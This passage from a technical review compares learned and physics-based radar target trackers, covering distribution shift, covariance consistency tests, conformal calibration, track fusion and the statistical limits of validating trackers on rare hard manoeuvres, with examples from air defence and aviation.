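This gives a miss of about 44 m after one second and about 670 m after four, by which time the aircraft has turned through 81 degrees. For a radar with errors of 120 m, a single 44 m miss is hard to distinguish from noise, but several in a row are easier to detect. A 670 m miss falls outside the 450 m gate of the earlier example, so a filter designed for a four-second scan would need a wider gate.

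Zhao and colleagues describe IMMNet's two turning filters as models of the maximum turn rate in each direction. If one filter assumes 10 degrees per second and the target turns at 20, its prediction still misses by about 340 m after four seconds. The learned gain might correct some of this error, but Zhao and colleagues tested no turns faster than those in the training data.

### Three learned motion models and a plain filter

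*Data-Driven Approaches for Modelling Target Behaviour* (Schlangen, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2024) compares three learned motion models with an extended Kalman filter that assumes nearly constant velocity. The group, led by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, tested the learned models both on targets that moved as in the training data and on targets that moved differently.

The first learned model is a recurrent network that replaces the prediction step of a Kalman filter. It predicts the next velocity, with a covariance, from the sequence of past states, and the usual update step follows. The second is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next speed and heading from similar moments in the training data. It works inside a particle filter, which represents the target's possible positions as a cloud of weighted samples. The third is an IMM filter that keeps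 its hand-written equations and learns only their parameters, such as the transition probabilities and noise levels. It learns these from the plots alone, without the target's true positions. On the simulated data, training took about half an hour for the IMM filter and more than six hours for the network.

The simulated targets flew at about 10 m/s and turned left and right at 10 to 15 degrees per second. The hexacopter flew for 439 seconds under manual control, and the learned models trained on the last 160 seconds, which included several sharp turns. The boat, a rigid inflatable on the Firth of Forth in Scotland, provided 3.8 hours of training data and 3 hours of test data from two different days. The table gives the RMSE in metres, first for the prediction and then after the filter has used the new plot.

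| Tracker | Simulation, predicted | Simulation, updated | Hexacopter, predicted | Hexacopter, updated | Boat, predicted | Boat, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kalman filter | 15.6 | 13.5 | 2.66 | 1.47 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| IMM, learned settings | 14.9 | 12.9 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| Recurrent network | 13.8 | 13.1 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 | 14.4 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 54.3 | 51.1 |
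| Plots without a filter | – | 14.4 | – | 1.46 | – | 29.9 |

The recurrent network predicted best in simulation, where the training and test flights came from the same generator. On the hexacopter, it ranked third. Schlangen and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small for a neural network, and that the two parts of the flight may have differed.

The boat's training data lasted about 85 times as long, yet the network did worse. The boat sailed in the same waters on both days and repeated the same hook-shaped manoeuvre. But the training data contained hardly any speeds above 4 m/s, while most of the test data lay between 5 and 12 m/s. The network's prediction error was twice the IMM filter's. Even after the update, its error was larger than the raw plots' error, so displaying the plots with no tracker would have been more accurate.

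Schlangen and colleagues simulated the radar plots from real GPS tracks of the hexacopter and the boat, to keep sensor faults out of the comparison. None of the targets was fast, and at 10 m/s a turn of 15 degrees per second is an acceleration of only about a quarter of a g. The comparison is good evidence that a modest shift from the training data can ruin a learned motion model, but a test on one boat doesn't show how large the loss would be for aircraft.

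### Why the physical model held up

The IMM filter was trained on data from the same slow boat but still tracked the fast one, because its equations work at any speed. In its simplest motion model, the next position is the current position plus the velocity times the time interval, which holds at both 3 m/s and 10 m/s. Training only set the filter's estimates of how much the velocity was likely to change and how noisy the plots were.

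The recurrent network has to supply the velocity itself, and no training example constrained its output for a boat at 10 m/s. If it outputs 4 m/s instead, then at five plots per second each prediction falls a further 1.2 m short. If the filter corrects 5% of the position error at each plot, the lag grows until the correction equals the new shortfall, at 1.2/0.05 = 24 m. These numbers are illustrative, but a lag of that size would explain much of the network's error.

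The Gaussian process failed for a related reason. It weights each training example by a similarity that shrinks with distance. For speed alone, the similarity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-s')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where s is the current speed, s′ is the speed in the training example and ℓ is a length scale. With a length scale of 2 m/s, an example at 4 m/s has a similarity of only 0.01 to a boat at 10 m/s. The training data then have almost no influence, and the prediction falls back on a default value, which is often zero.

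A physical model also extrapolates only as far as its assumptions hold. Ford (2022), in *Nonlinear Target Tracking Methods for Near-Radially Inbound Targets*, developed conventional filters for anti-ship missiles that assume the missile is heading for the ship. In simulation, these filters tracked such missiles more accurately than older filters. To handle missiles that flew differently, Ford combined several models in an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter, which could track more types of target than any single filter.

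### The case for learning

Researchers who favour learned trackers reply that fixed motion models are also wrong in hard manoeuvres. The hexacopter results support this. The plain Kalman filter had the largest prediction error of the four trackers, and even after the measurement update its estimates were no more accurate than the raw plots. The recurrent network outperformed it with only 160 seconds of training data.

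*Robust Unscented Kalman Filtering via Recurrent Meta-Adaptation of Sigma-Point Weights* (Majewski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned filter on manoeuvres absent from its training data. An unscented Kalman filter represents its uncertainty with a small set of sample points, moves each point according to the motion model and averages them with fixed weights. In the learned version, a recurrent network computes new weights at every step from the history of differences between the measurements and the filter's predictions.

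Majewski and colleagues trained their filter on simulated targets that flew steady turns at 10 to 30 m/s. On average, one measurement in ten was an outlier with much larger noise. In 1,000 runs under these conditions, the learned filter's average error was 6.3 m, compared with 17.8 m for an unscented filter with optimised settings and 18.5 m for an optimised IMM filter. They then made the targets weave, with peak accelerations of 10 to 20 m/s² along each axis, and doubled the variance of the outliers. The errors rose to 44.6 m for the learned filter, 49.7 m for the unscented filter and 58.0 m for the IMM filter.

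The learned filter was still the most accurate, but its error grew sevenfold, while the errors of the other two filters grew about threefold. The learned filter's lead over the optimised unscented filter shrank from 65% to 10%. A buyer who had seen only the first set of results would have expected far more from it. Majewski and colleagues changed the motion and the noise together, so we can't tell from the results which change increased the errors more.

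The hexacopter results also give only limited support for neural networks. The plain filter did worst, but the IMM filter with learned settings did best, and after the update it was the most accurate tracker in all three of Schlangen and colleagues' tests. At least for slow targets and modest amounts of data, learning helped most when it adjusted a physical model instead of replacing it.

### Can a tracker adapt while it runs?

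When conditions differ from the training data, the usual remedy is more training. *Differentiable Adaptive Kalman Filtering via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that researchers on learned filters have typically dealt with drifting noise by enlarging the training set or fine-tuning offline, and proposes a filter that adapts in use. *MetaKoopman* also adapts in use, starting from an estimate of how things move that it learned across many environments and revising it from recent measurements.

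Several versions of KalmanNet have the same aim. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes one in which a second network adjusts KalmanNet to different noise levels. Another uses meta-learning, which prepares a model to learn quickly from a few new examples. Zhang, Ni and colleagues object in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) that the first copes only with limited variation and the second needs new trajectories with known true states.

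In CASA-KalmanNet, a monitoring network examines KalmanNet's innovations, the differences between predicted and actual measurements, and estimates whether the filter has become unreliable. If so, the system retrains KalmanNet during use to reduce those differences, and it retrains more strongly when the monitor's score is worse.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues tested this on the recorded path of a ground robot, with simulated position measurements. Halfway through each test they increased the noise variance 500-fold and gave none of the filters the new value. The frozen KalmanNet ended with a squared error of 9.12 dB, against −4.15 dB for a plain Kalman filter with its old settings and −10.36 dB for CASA-KalmanNet. The frozen network's squared error was about 21 times the plain filter's, and CASA-KalmanNet's was about a quarter of the plain filter's. A KalmanNet that retrained at every step, with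 no monitor to limit the retraining, also did worse than the plain filter, at −1.12 dB.

Adaptation more than closed the gap in that test, but not in simulations where a Kalman filter was given the correct new settings. After a sudden change in process noise in one simulation, the frozen KalmanNet scored −6.40 dB, CASA-KalmanNet −11.44 dB and the informed Kalman filter −17.87 dB, where lower is better. When the motion model itself changed, the scores were −6.84, −11.61 and −26.52 dB. No real tracker would know the correct settings for an unfamiliar target, but the difference between the informed filter's score and CASA-KalmanNet's indicates how much accuracy adaptation failed to recover.

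New ways of flying are probably harder to adapt to than new noise levels. Zhang, Ni and colleagues expect large structural changes in the motion to require an extra step to identify the new motion, because the innovations depend on a reasonably accurate motion model. Each of their test runs had only one change, of a type included in the monitor's training data.

Hard manoeuvres also leave little time to adapt. An aircraft in the 9 g turn changes its heading by 90 degrees in about 4.5 seconds, and a radar with a four-second scan gets only one or two plots in that time. Online retraining therefore has almost no new data to use before the turn is over. It is better suited to lasting changes, such as a degraded sensor or a new type of drone that stays in view for minutes.

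### When an opponent causes the shift

An opponent can deliberately create conditions that the training data lacked, and can choose the ones a tracker handles worst. Jamming can hide a target in noise or produce false echoes. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) simulated false echoes against conventional trackers, and an unprotected tracker followed them away from the real target. Trackers with a built-in model of the jammer stayed on the target, improved accuracy by up to 20 m and recovered within about five updates of a 3 g turn.

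In one of the protected trackers, the estimated probability of jamming fell to zero when the false echoes were more than 100 m from the target, although the jamming continued. The tracker's position estimate did not suffer, because the false echoes were too far away to mislead it. But an operator who relied on the estimated probability would have concluded that the jamming had stopped.

Much of the research on deliberate attacks against learned trackers concerns road vehicles. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) reviews attacks on camera-based trackers and finds weaknesses in both learned detection and data association. In one study it covers, two trackers failed to follow pedestrians in later frames. *Adversarial Attacks on LiDAR-Based Tracking Across Road Users* (2024) reports that trackers using laser scanners lost significant accuracy on both cars and pedestrians when the attacker knew the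 model. Learned radar trackers could plausibly have similar weaknesses, but these results do not give a failure rate for air defence, where the sensors are different and an opponent may not know the model.

New or modified weapons can also fly in ways the training data lacked. The evidence from Ukraine concerns Patriot, an American air defence system, though public accounts do not describe its tracker as a learned one. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025), citing a Financial Times investigation, says that Russia modified its Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles to dive steeply or turn sharply near their targets. Army Recognition's summary of the same investigation says that Ukraine's interception rate fell from about 37% in August 2025 to about 6% in September. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic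 Missiles* quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman as saying that such manoeuvres make it harder for Patriot's software to predict the interception point, though interception remains possible.

These percentages need care because one or two nights can change a monthly rate considerably, and some of the targets may have been outside Patriot's protection. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, counts 67 interceptions of 179 ballistic missiles from June to September 2025. Six engagements account for 52 of the 67, and Ukraine intercepted none in 36 of the 50 attacks. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that the rate improved again in November.

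The cause is also uncertain, and RUSI considers both a steeper trajectory and better decoys plausible. A missile on a steeper path descends faster, and the force available for turning grows with the square of its speed. But an interceptor can miss even a perfectly tracked missile if it cannot match the missile's turn, so the figures do not show that Patriot lost track of its targets. If Patriot had used a learned tracker, it would have been trained on data from before the modification, and its developers would have needed recordings of the new dives to retrain it.

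### False positions in civil surveillance

Civil surveillance already faces a large and lasting shift in its data. Many airliners use the ADS-B system to broadcast positions they get from satellite navigation, which jamming can block and false signals can distort. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), from EUROCONTROL and the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, says that interference contaminates surveillance data and assumes that it will persist for the foreseeable future. EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin on the problem in July.

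GPS interference affects many flights. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, counts about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in around 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* covers a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries on the first four months of 2025. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and over 40% in some areas. Interference can also happen far from any war. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, describes a single jammer that maintenance staff accidentally switched on in the Netherlands in 2021. It caused gaps in the broadcasts of 93 aircraft, several of them in the same control sector.

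A tracker can detect a gap in position reports and fall back on radar. A false position is harder to handle, especially if the aircraft labels it as reliable. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million broadcasts over Northeast Asia from December 2025 to February 2026. For about five weeks of that period, an official notice warned pilots that GPS was unreliable around Incheon in South Korea. During those weeks, Park and colleagues confirmed 3,065 abnormal positions from 1,228 aircraft, and more than 99% of those positions carried high quality indicators. They also found 250 clusters of abnormal positions, compared with none in the four weeks before the notice took effect.

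Other systems depend on those indicators. EASA's jamming monitor relies for now on the integrity value in each broadcast, which ranges from 0 to 11, with 7 as the boundary between good and bad. Nearly all of the anomalies near Korea had a value of 7 or more, so a check of this kind would have missed them. A fusion network trained on clean broadcasts could learn to rely on high values in the same way, and an engineer could write the same reliance into a fixed weighting rule. Recorded broadcasts are also a convenient source of true positions for training, so false positions could enter the training data unnoticed.

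Park and colleagues instead compared each suspicious position with the other reports from the same aircraft. During the warning period, their first screening found 54,309 apparent jumps, but 93% of these fitted the surrounding track. Errors in the receivers' clocks can produce such jumps even when the position is correct. A tracker that rejected every jump would therefore have discarded many more good positions than false ones.

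## Does a learned tracker know when it is wrong?

Nearly all of the false positions near Korea were labelled as reliable. A tracker similarly labels its own output with a covariance, an estimate of how large its errors are likely to be. The tracker is overconfident if its errors are larger than the covariance indicates, and overcautious if they are smaller.

Other parts of the system use the covariance. It sets the size of the gate in which the tracker looks for the next plot, and the weight of each source in sensor fusion. Suppose two radars each locate an aircraft with a real error of 100 m, but the tracker for one of them gives its error as 50 m. Fusion weights each source by the inverse of its stated variance, so the overconfident source gets 80% of the weight. The fused track has a stated error of 45 m and a real error of 82 m, whereas equal weights would have given a real error of 71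 m. The stated error also affects how far operators and weapon systems rely on a track. If a crew passes tracks to a fire-control radar only when the stated error is below 50 m, they will pass this one even though its real error is 82 m.

### Two tests of a stated error

Engineers call a tracker consistent if its real errors match its covariance. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, define the two standard tests of this, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) and the normalised innovation squared (NIS):

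$$\text{NEES}=(x_t-\hat{x}_{t|t})^{\top}\Sigma_{t|t}^{-1}(x_t-\hat{x}_{t|t}), \qquad \text{NIS}=(y_t-H\hat{x}_{t|t-1})^{\top}S_t^{-1}(y_t-H\hat{x}_{t|t-1})$$

NEES is the squared error of the estimate divided by the variance the tracker calculated for it. NIS is the squared innovation divided by its calculated variance. In the first jet example, the innovation and its calculated standard deviation were both 150 m, so the NIS was 1. If the jet's true position was 10,350 m, the estimate was off by 46 m and its calculated standard deviation was 72 m, so the NEES was 0.41.

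A single NEES value is not very informative, but the average over many should equal the number of quantities being estimated, which is 1 for a distance along a line and 2 for a position on a map. A higher average means the tracker is overconfident. Ko and Shafieezadeh's 99% acceptance band for the average NEES runs from 4.54 to 5.48 for 300 simulated runs with five quantities in the state.

NEES can be computed only in simulations and instrumented trials, where the target's true state is known, whereas NIS needs only plots. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes averaging a filter's NIS over a window of recent measurements while the filter is in use. For ten two-dimensional plots from a consistent filter, that average falls between 0.96 and 3.42 in 95% of cases. But a radar with a four-second scan takes 40 seconds to deliver ten plots, long enough for a fighter in the 9 g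 turn described earlier to fly two full circles.

### A gate that is too small

A tracker usually sets its gate with a limit on the NIS. For two-dimensional plots, a limit of 9.21 should admit 99% of the plots that come from the target. If the real covariance of the innovations is c times the stated one, the share of true plots that the gate misses is

$$P(\text{miss})=\exp\left(-\frac{9.21}{2c}\right)$$

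With c = 1, this gives 1%. With c = 4, which means errors only twice as large as stated, it gives 32%.

Suppose the tracker deletes a track after three misses in a row, the radar always detects the target, and misses are independent. The well-calibrated gate would lose the track about once in a million scans, or once in 47 days at four seconds per scan, while the overconfident gate would lose it after 45 scans on average, or three minutes. Real misses are not independent, because in a turn the errors grow in the same direction from scan to scan, so the track is lost sooner. A conventional filter partly compensates because its covariance grows after each miss and widens the gate.

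The gate also removes evidence of its own failure, because plots outside it never enter the NIS calculation. With c = 4, the NIS averages 8 over all true plots but only 3.7 over the accepted ones. A consistent tracker's accepted plots would average 1.9, so a fourfold understatement looks like a twofold one.

### KalmanNet on recorded car radar

KalmanNet has no covariance output, but *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) shows how to work backwards to one from its gain. In one dimension, the predicted variance is

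$$\Sigma_{t|t-1}=\frac{K_tR}{1-K_t}$$

For the jet, with a gain of 0.36 and a radar error of 120 m, the formula gives a prediction error of 90 m, which is correct. If the network wrongly chose a gain of 0.10, the formula would give 40 m, whatever the actual error. The method also needs at least as many measurements as there are quantities in the state, so it cannot be used with a radar that measures only position when the tracker also estimates velocity.

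Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), a team led by Mercedes-Benz, tested KalmanNet's consistency on recorded radar data in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*. They trained it on RadarScenes, a public set of recordings from four radars mounted on a car. The training data contained about 3.1 million radar measurements of other vehicles, in 5,003 sequences of 100 steps. The dataset's labels identified which reflections came from which vehicle, so the test covered state estimation but not data association.

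The team then recorded two new drives with the same radar arrangement and a precise reference system. In the first, the observed car drove a figure of eight, a common stress test for automotive trackers. In the second, the radar car followed the observed car along a road. The benchmark was an IMM filter that had not been tuned for either drive.

| Drive | Filter | Position RMSE (m) | Velocity RMSE (m/s) | Acceleration RMSE (m/s²) |
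|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | KalmanNet | 1.23 | 2.98 | 17.96 |
| Figure of eight | IMM | 1.08 | 1.28 | 13.84 |
| Following | KalmanNet | 0.92 | 1.59 | 12.45 |
| Following | IMM | 0.90 | 0.45 | 4.19 |

The two filters had similar position errors, but KalmanNet's velocity error was more than twice the IMM filter's in the first drive and three and a half times as large in the second. One likely reason is that training penalised only position errors. In the figure of eight, the acceleration RMSE exceeded 1 g for both filters, but large outliers inflated the IMM filter's RMSE. The IMM filter's mean absolute acceleration error was 1.8 and 1.5 m/s² along the two axes, compared with 9.9 and 4.0 m/s² for KalmanNet.

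Mehrfard and colleagues published consistency results for the figure-of-eight drive. KalmanNet's NIS fluctuated strongly and was mostly far above the upper limit of the 95% interval, while the IMM filter's NIS stayed inside the interval for most of the drive. NEES was generally above the limit for both filters, so both filters' error estimates were too low. KalmanNet had more NEES values inside the interval than the IMM filter, but its values were less stable.

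The IMM filter therefore passed the NIS test, which doesn't require true positions, but failed the test that does. A constant offset in the measurements can cause this, because the offset carries over into the prediction and cancels out of the innovation, the difference between measurement and prediction. A surveillance radar misaligned by 0.1 degrees would place an aircraft 100 km away about 175 m to one side, and the filter's NIS could still look normal.

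The paper does not explain how it obtained KalmanNet's covariance. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, a later paper by the same team, cites this evaluation as evidence that KalmanNet's internal memory cannot be used directly as a covariance. The NIS result may therefore reflect a covariance that the network was never trained to estimate accurately.

### From cars to aircraft

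The problem with the training objective also applies to aircraft, because training a tracker only to reduce position errors does little to make it estimate those errors correctly. But a car 20 m away returns several reflections from different parts of its body, while a distant aircraft usually produces a single plot. The car test was also easier in one respect, because the researchers converted the radar's Doppler readings into a full velocity measurement, whereas many air surveillance trackers have to infer velocity from successive positions several seconds apart.

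Ko and Shafieezadeh simulated something closer to an air target. A single radar measured the range and bearing of an object that flew at 15 to 35 m/s and turned in response to commands that the filters did not receive. One plot in ten contained glint, a sudden false shift in the target's apparent position. KalmanNet's position error averaged 123 m, compared with 92 m for an unscented Kalman filter and 122 m for the raw plots. On clean plots, KalmanNet's error was 53 m and the unscented filter's was 90 m, but on plots with glint the errors were 355 m and 115 m. KalmanNet had learned to follow the latest plot closely, and because it produced no covariance, it gave no warning when that plot was bad.

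### Networks that output a covariance

The most direct remedy is to train a network to state its own errors. *Recursive KalmanNet* has a second network for this purpose, and its training minimises

$$e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e+\log\det\Sigma$$

where e is the error of the estimate. The first term punishes a covariance that is too small for the error, and the second punishes one that is needlessly large. In one dimension, the sum is smallest when the stated variance equals the average squared error.

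That balance holds for the training data. The *Recursive KalmanNet* team later tested the filter on simulated measurements whose noise jumped fivefold halfway through each run. One version had trained on such jumps and two only on constant noise. Shortly after the jump, the average NEES was 2.1 for the first version, close to the correct value of 2, but 3.3 and 2.8 for the other two. A plain Kalman filter with a fixed, incorrect noise setting scored 2.5. All three networks adjusted their gains to the new noise, but the two trained on constant noise produced only covariances like those in their training data.

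The later Mercedes-Benz filter, tested on recorded traffic, combined a learned covariance with separate learned parts for each sensor. The NEES for position should fall inside the chosen interval 90% of the time. The best versions reached 77% on one dataset and 60% on another, while two classical filters, neither tuned closely to the data, reached at most 45% and 37%. On the second dataset, one version usually overestimated its own error but occasionally underestimated it badly. Its median NEES was 0.44, where 1.39 would be correct, but its mean was 4.5 even after the researchers had removed the largest 5% of values.

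Ko and Shafieezadeh's own filter keeps the whole unscented Kalman filter, including its covariance. One network adjusts the assumed noise at each step, another makes a limited correction to the gain, and training penalises inconsistency as well as error. In the glint simulation, this filter had the lowest position error, at 76 m, and its NEES stayed in or near the acceptance band for much of each run.

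They also tested it on 11 indoor drone-racing flights, holding out each flight in turn and training on the other ten. Its 95% regions contained the true state 91.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the unscented filter. The test concerned navigation with the drone's own motion sensor, not radar. Both the predictions and the velocities treated as measurements came from that sensor, so its errors entered twice, which may partly explain the unscented filter's low coverage. Because every flight was an indoor racing flight, the result is evidence about new flights of that kind but does not show how well the method handles new manoeuvres.

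### Uncertainty from disagreement

An ensemble runs several versions of a network and uses the differences between their outputs to measure uncertainty. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) does this with 20 versions of KalmanNet, each with a different random set of connections switched off. The average of the outputs is the estimate, and their spread is the covariance. The approach is Bayesian in that it treats the network's parameters as uncertain rather than fixed.

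An estimator's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and the spread among versions of a learned filter captures only the variance. If all 20 versions lag about 300 m behind a turning aircraft but differ from one another by 30 m, the filter's reported error is 30 m. *Bayesian KalmanNet* acknowledges that its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased in general. Its design also assumes that the underlying motion and measurement models do not change, and a manoeuvre outside the training data breaks that assumption.

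In Ko and Shafieezadeh's radar simulation, Bayesian KalmanNet overstated its uncertainty early in each run and understated it later, so a check of only the first few seconds would have missed the later overconfidence. On the drone flights, the regions it calculated to have a 95% chance of containing the true state did so 53.9% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It measures how far a tracker's stated errors are off on recorded flights, then resizes the stated region to match. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, adapted the method to Kalman-type filters. Their simplest version computes the NEES at a given moment in each of n calibration flights, for which the true state is known, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. The new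 limit is the value in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where α is the permitted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 flights and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th value. For a two-dimensional position, it would be about 6 if the tracker was consistent. If the real covariance was four times the stated one, it would be about 24, which doubles the region's width and restores 95% coverage.

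In one simulation with a wrong motion model, a filter's nominal 95% intervals missed the true state 90.75% of the time. After calibration they missed it 4.91% of the time, but were about three times as wide. A version that learned the shape of the interval missed it 4.97% of the time, with intervals only 1.3 times as wide.

The guarantee is an average over flights, so it can hold even when the region often fails on manoeuvring flights, which are the ones that matter. For example, if 92% of flights are steady and the region covers them 99% of the time, it can cover the remaining, manoeuvring flights only half the time and still reach 95% coverage overall.

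It also requires the new flight to be exchangeable with the calibration flights, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint statistics. Weisman and colleagues note that a change in operating conditions may violate this requirement. A missile with a terminal dive absent from the calibration flights would violate it.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Weighting cannot help with a manoeuvre that appears in none of the calibration flights. Another method gives more weight to recent cases and approximately maintains its coverage if the drift is small.

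Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, adjust the limit using data without known answers. In tests on image recognition, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. For a tracker, the equivalent would be larger regions.

Online methods adjust the limit after every miss. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) proves faster recovery from an abrupt change if the system predicts that change correctly. Weather and sales forecasters eventually learn the true outcome, but Weisman and colleagues point out that a tracker generally does not, because the target's true state stays hidden after each estimate.

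### Counting the same data twice

Air defence sites share tracks, and fusion software often treats each incoming track as independent evidence. But the tracks may rest on overlapping observations or a common motion model, or one may already contain data relayed from the other, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) explains for drones that share tracks of objects at sea. Two sites that run the same trained network would share its motion errors even if their radars were independent.

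Li describes two estimators that repeatedly exchange and fuse their estimates of one object. Suppose two sites begin with independent estimates, each with a 100 m error. One sends its estimate to the other, which fuses the two and sends the result back. After six such exchanges, the stated error is 22 m and the real error is 73 m, although no radar has delivered a new plot. A map region calculated from the stated error to contain the aircraft 99% of the time would contain it only 34% of the time.

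The track then responds too slowly to new evidence. If the next plot has an error of 100 m, a filter that uses the stated 22 m moves only about 5% of the way towards it, whereas the real error would justify moving about 35%. If the aircraft turns, both sites' tracks stay on the old course for longer, and each appears to confirm the other.

A standard defence is covariance intersection, which combines two estimates without assuming that they are independent:

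$$\Sigma^{-1}=\omega\Sigma_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)\Sigma_2^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x}=\Sigma\left(\omega\Sigma_1^{-1}\hat{x}_1+(1-\omega)\Sigma_2^{-1}\hat{x}_2\right)$$

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), ordinary fusion of two copies of one estimate reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates are independent, because fusing two estimates with errors of 100 m gives a stated error of 100 m instead of 71 m. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore recommends that stations exchange innovations where possible, since these are closer to independent, and keep checking NIS and NEES.

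Covariance intersection protects against double-counting shared data, but only if no incoming covariance understates the actual error. Engineers often choose the weight ω to make the combined covariance as small as possible, and in one dimension that gives all the weight to the source with the smallest reported error. If a learned tracker is 300 m behind a turning aircraft but reports an error of 20 m, and a conventional tracker correctly reports 100 m, the fused track uses only the learned tracker's estimate.

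## How can a tracker be validated for manoeuvres that are rarely recorded?

A tracker's covariance gives little warning of errors on manoeuvres missing from its training and calibration data, so a buyer needs other evidence of how often it will lose targets making those manoeuvres. The buyer could count successes and failures in tests, but would need a very large number of tests to rule out rare failures.

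Suppose the requirement is fewer than one track loss in 10,000 hard manoeuvres. If the tracker loses each target with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the loss rate after a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Bounding the loss rate at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 hard manoeuvres with no losses, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one loss. If one recorded flight in 1,000 contains such a manoeuvre, collecting 30,000 of them requires about 30 million recorded flights.

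Good trackers can easily fail this test. A tracker that loses one target in 20,000 has half the permitted loss rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a loss. For a 90% chance, it would have to lose no more than about one target in 285,000. Real trials are also not fully independent, because turns by the same pilot in the same aircraft resemble each other, so 30,000 of them provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would.

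Testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with no prior opinion of the software's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of a further t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). By the same rule, 30,000 manoeuvres without a failure give only a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will also be free of failures.

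A good development record is weaker evidence of reliability than one might hope. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or 92%. Statistical testing also has limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for the most critical software but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

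One loss in 10,000 is a much less demanding target, and it can be tested in simulation. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing becomes practical when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each input quickly. Hard manoeuvres meet both conditions. If each takes a minute and a simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, 30,000 of them take five hours. The difficulty is then ensuring that the simulated manoeuvres resemble real ones.

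### Flying the manoeuvres on purpose

An air force can order its aircraft to make hard turns and get their true positions from their satellite and inertial navigation. *Validating the Modeling and Simulation of a Generic Tracking Radar* (Lambert, Vogel and colleagues, 2009), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study for the US Missile Defense Agency, calls repeated experiments the best way to test a sensor. It adds that they are often too expensive and can almost never be repeated under the same conditions, for example because the weather changes.

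Flying 30,000 hard turns would take 1,500 sorties at 20 turns per sortie. At an illustrative $30,000 per sortie, the trial would cost $45 million, which may be affordable for a major weapon system. But it would cover only what the air force's own pilots and aircraft can do, and an enemy missile may fly quite differently.

The air force could also record the radar plots and replay them through later trackers. This works for a rotating antenna, which sweeps the whole sky whatever the tracker does. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, often towards where the tracker predicts the target will be, so a different tracker would have pointed the beam elsewhere and received different plots. For such a radar, replaying a recording only partly tests any tracker other than the one in use when it was made.

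### Six shared flights

Researchers can at least compare trackers on the same simulated flights. *Benchmark Problem for Radar Resource Allocation and Tracking Maneuvering Targets* (Blair and Watson, 1996), written for the US Navy, provides a program that simulates a phased-array radar, a jammer and six target flights. The targets range from a cargo aircraft that makes 2 g and 3 g turns to a fighter that starts at 426 m/s and turns at up to 7 g. A tracker may lose no more than 4% of its tracks, and those that meet this limit are ranked by how little radar energy and time they use.

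In an earlier round in 1994, a simple fixed-gain filter needed an observation of the target every 0.85 seconds on average, and a standard Kalman filter needed one about every second. An IMM filter with three models needed one only every 1.5 seconds, or every 2.3 seconds if it also set the time of the next observation. A shared test problem makes it harder to make a new method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned competitor, as may have happened in IMMNet's tests.

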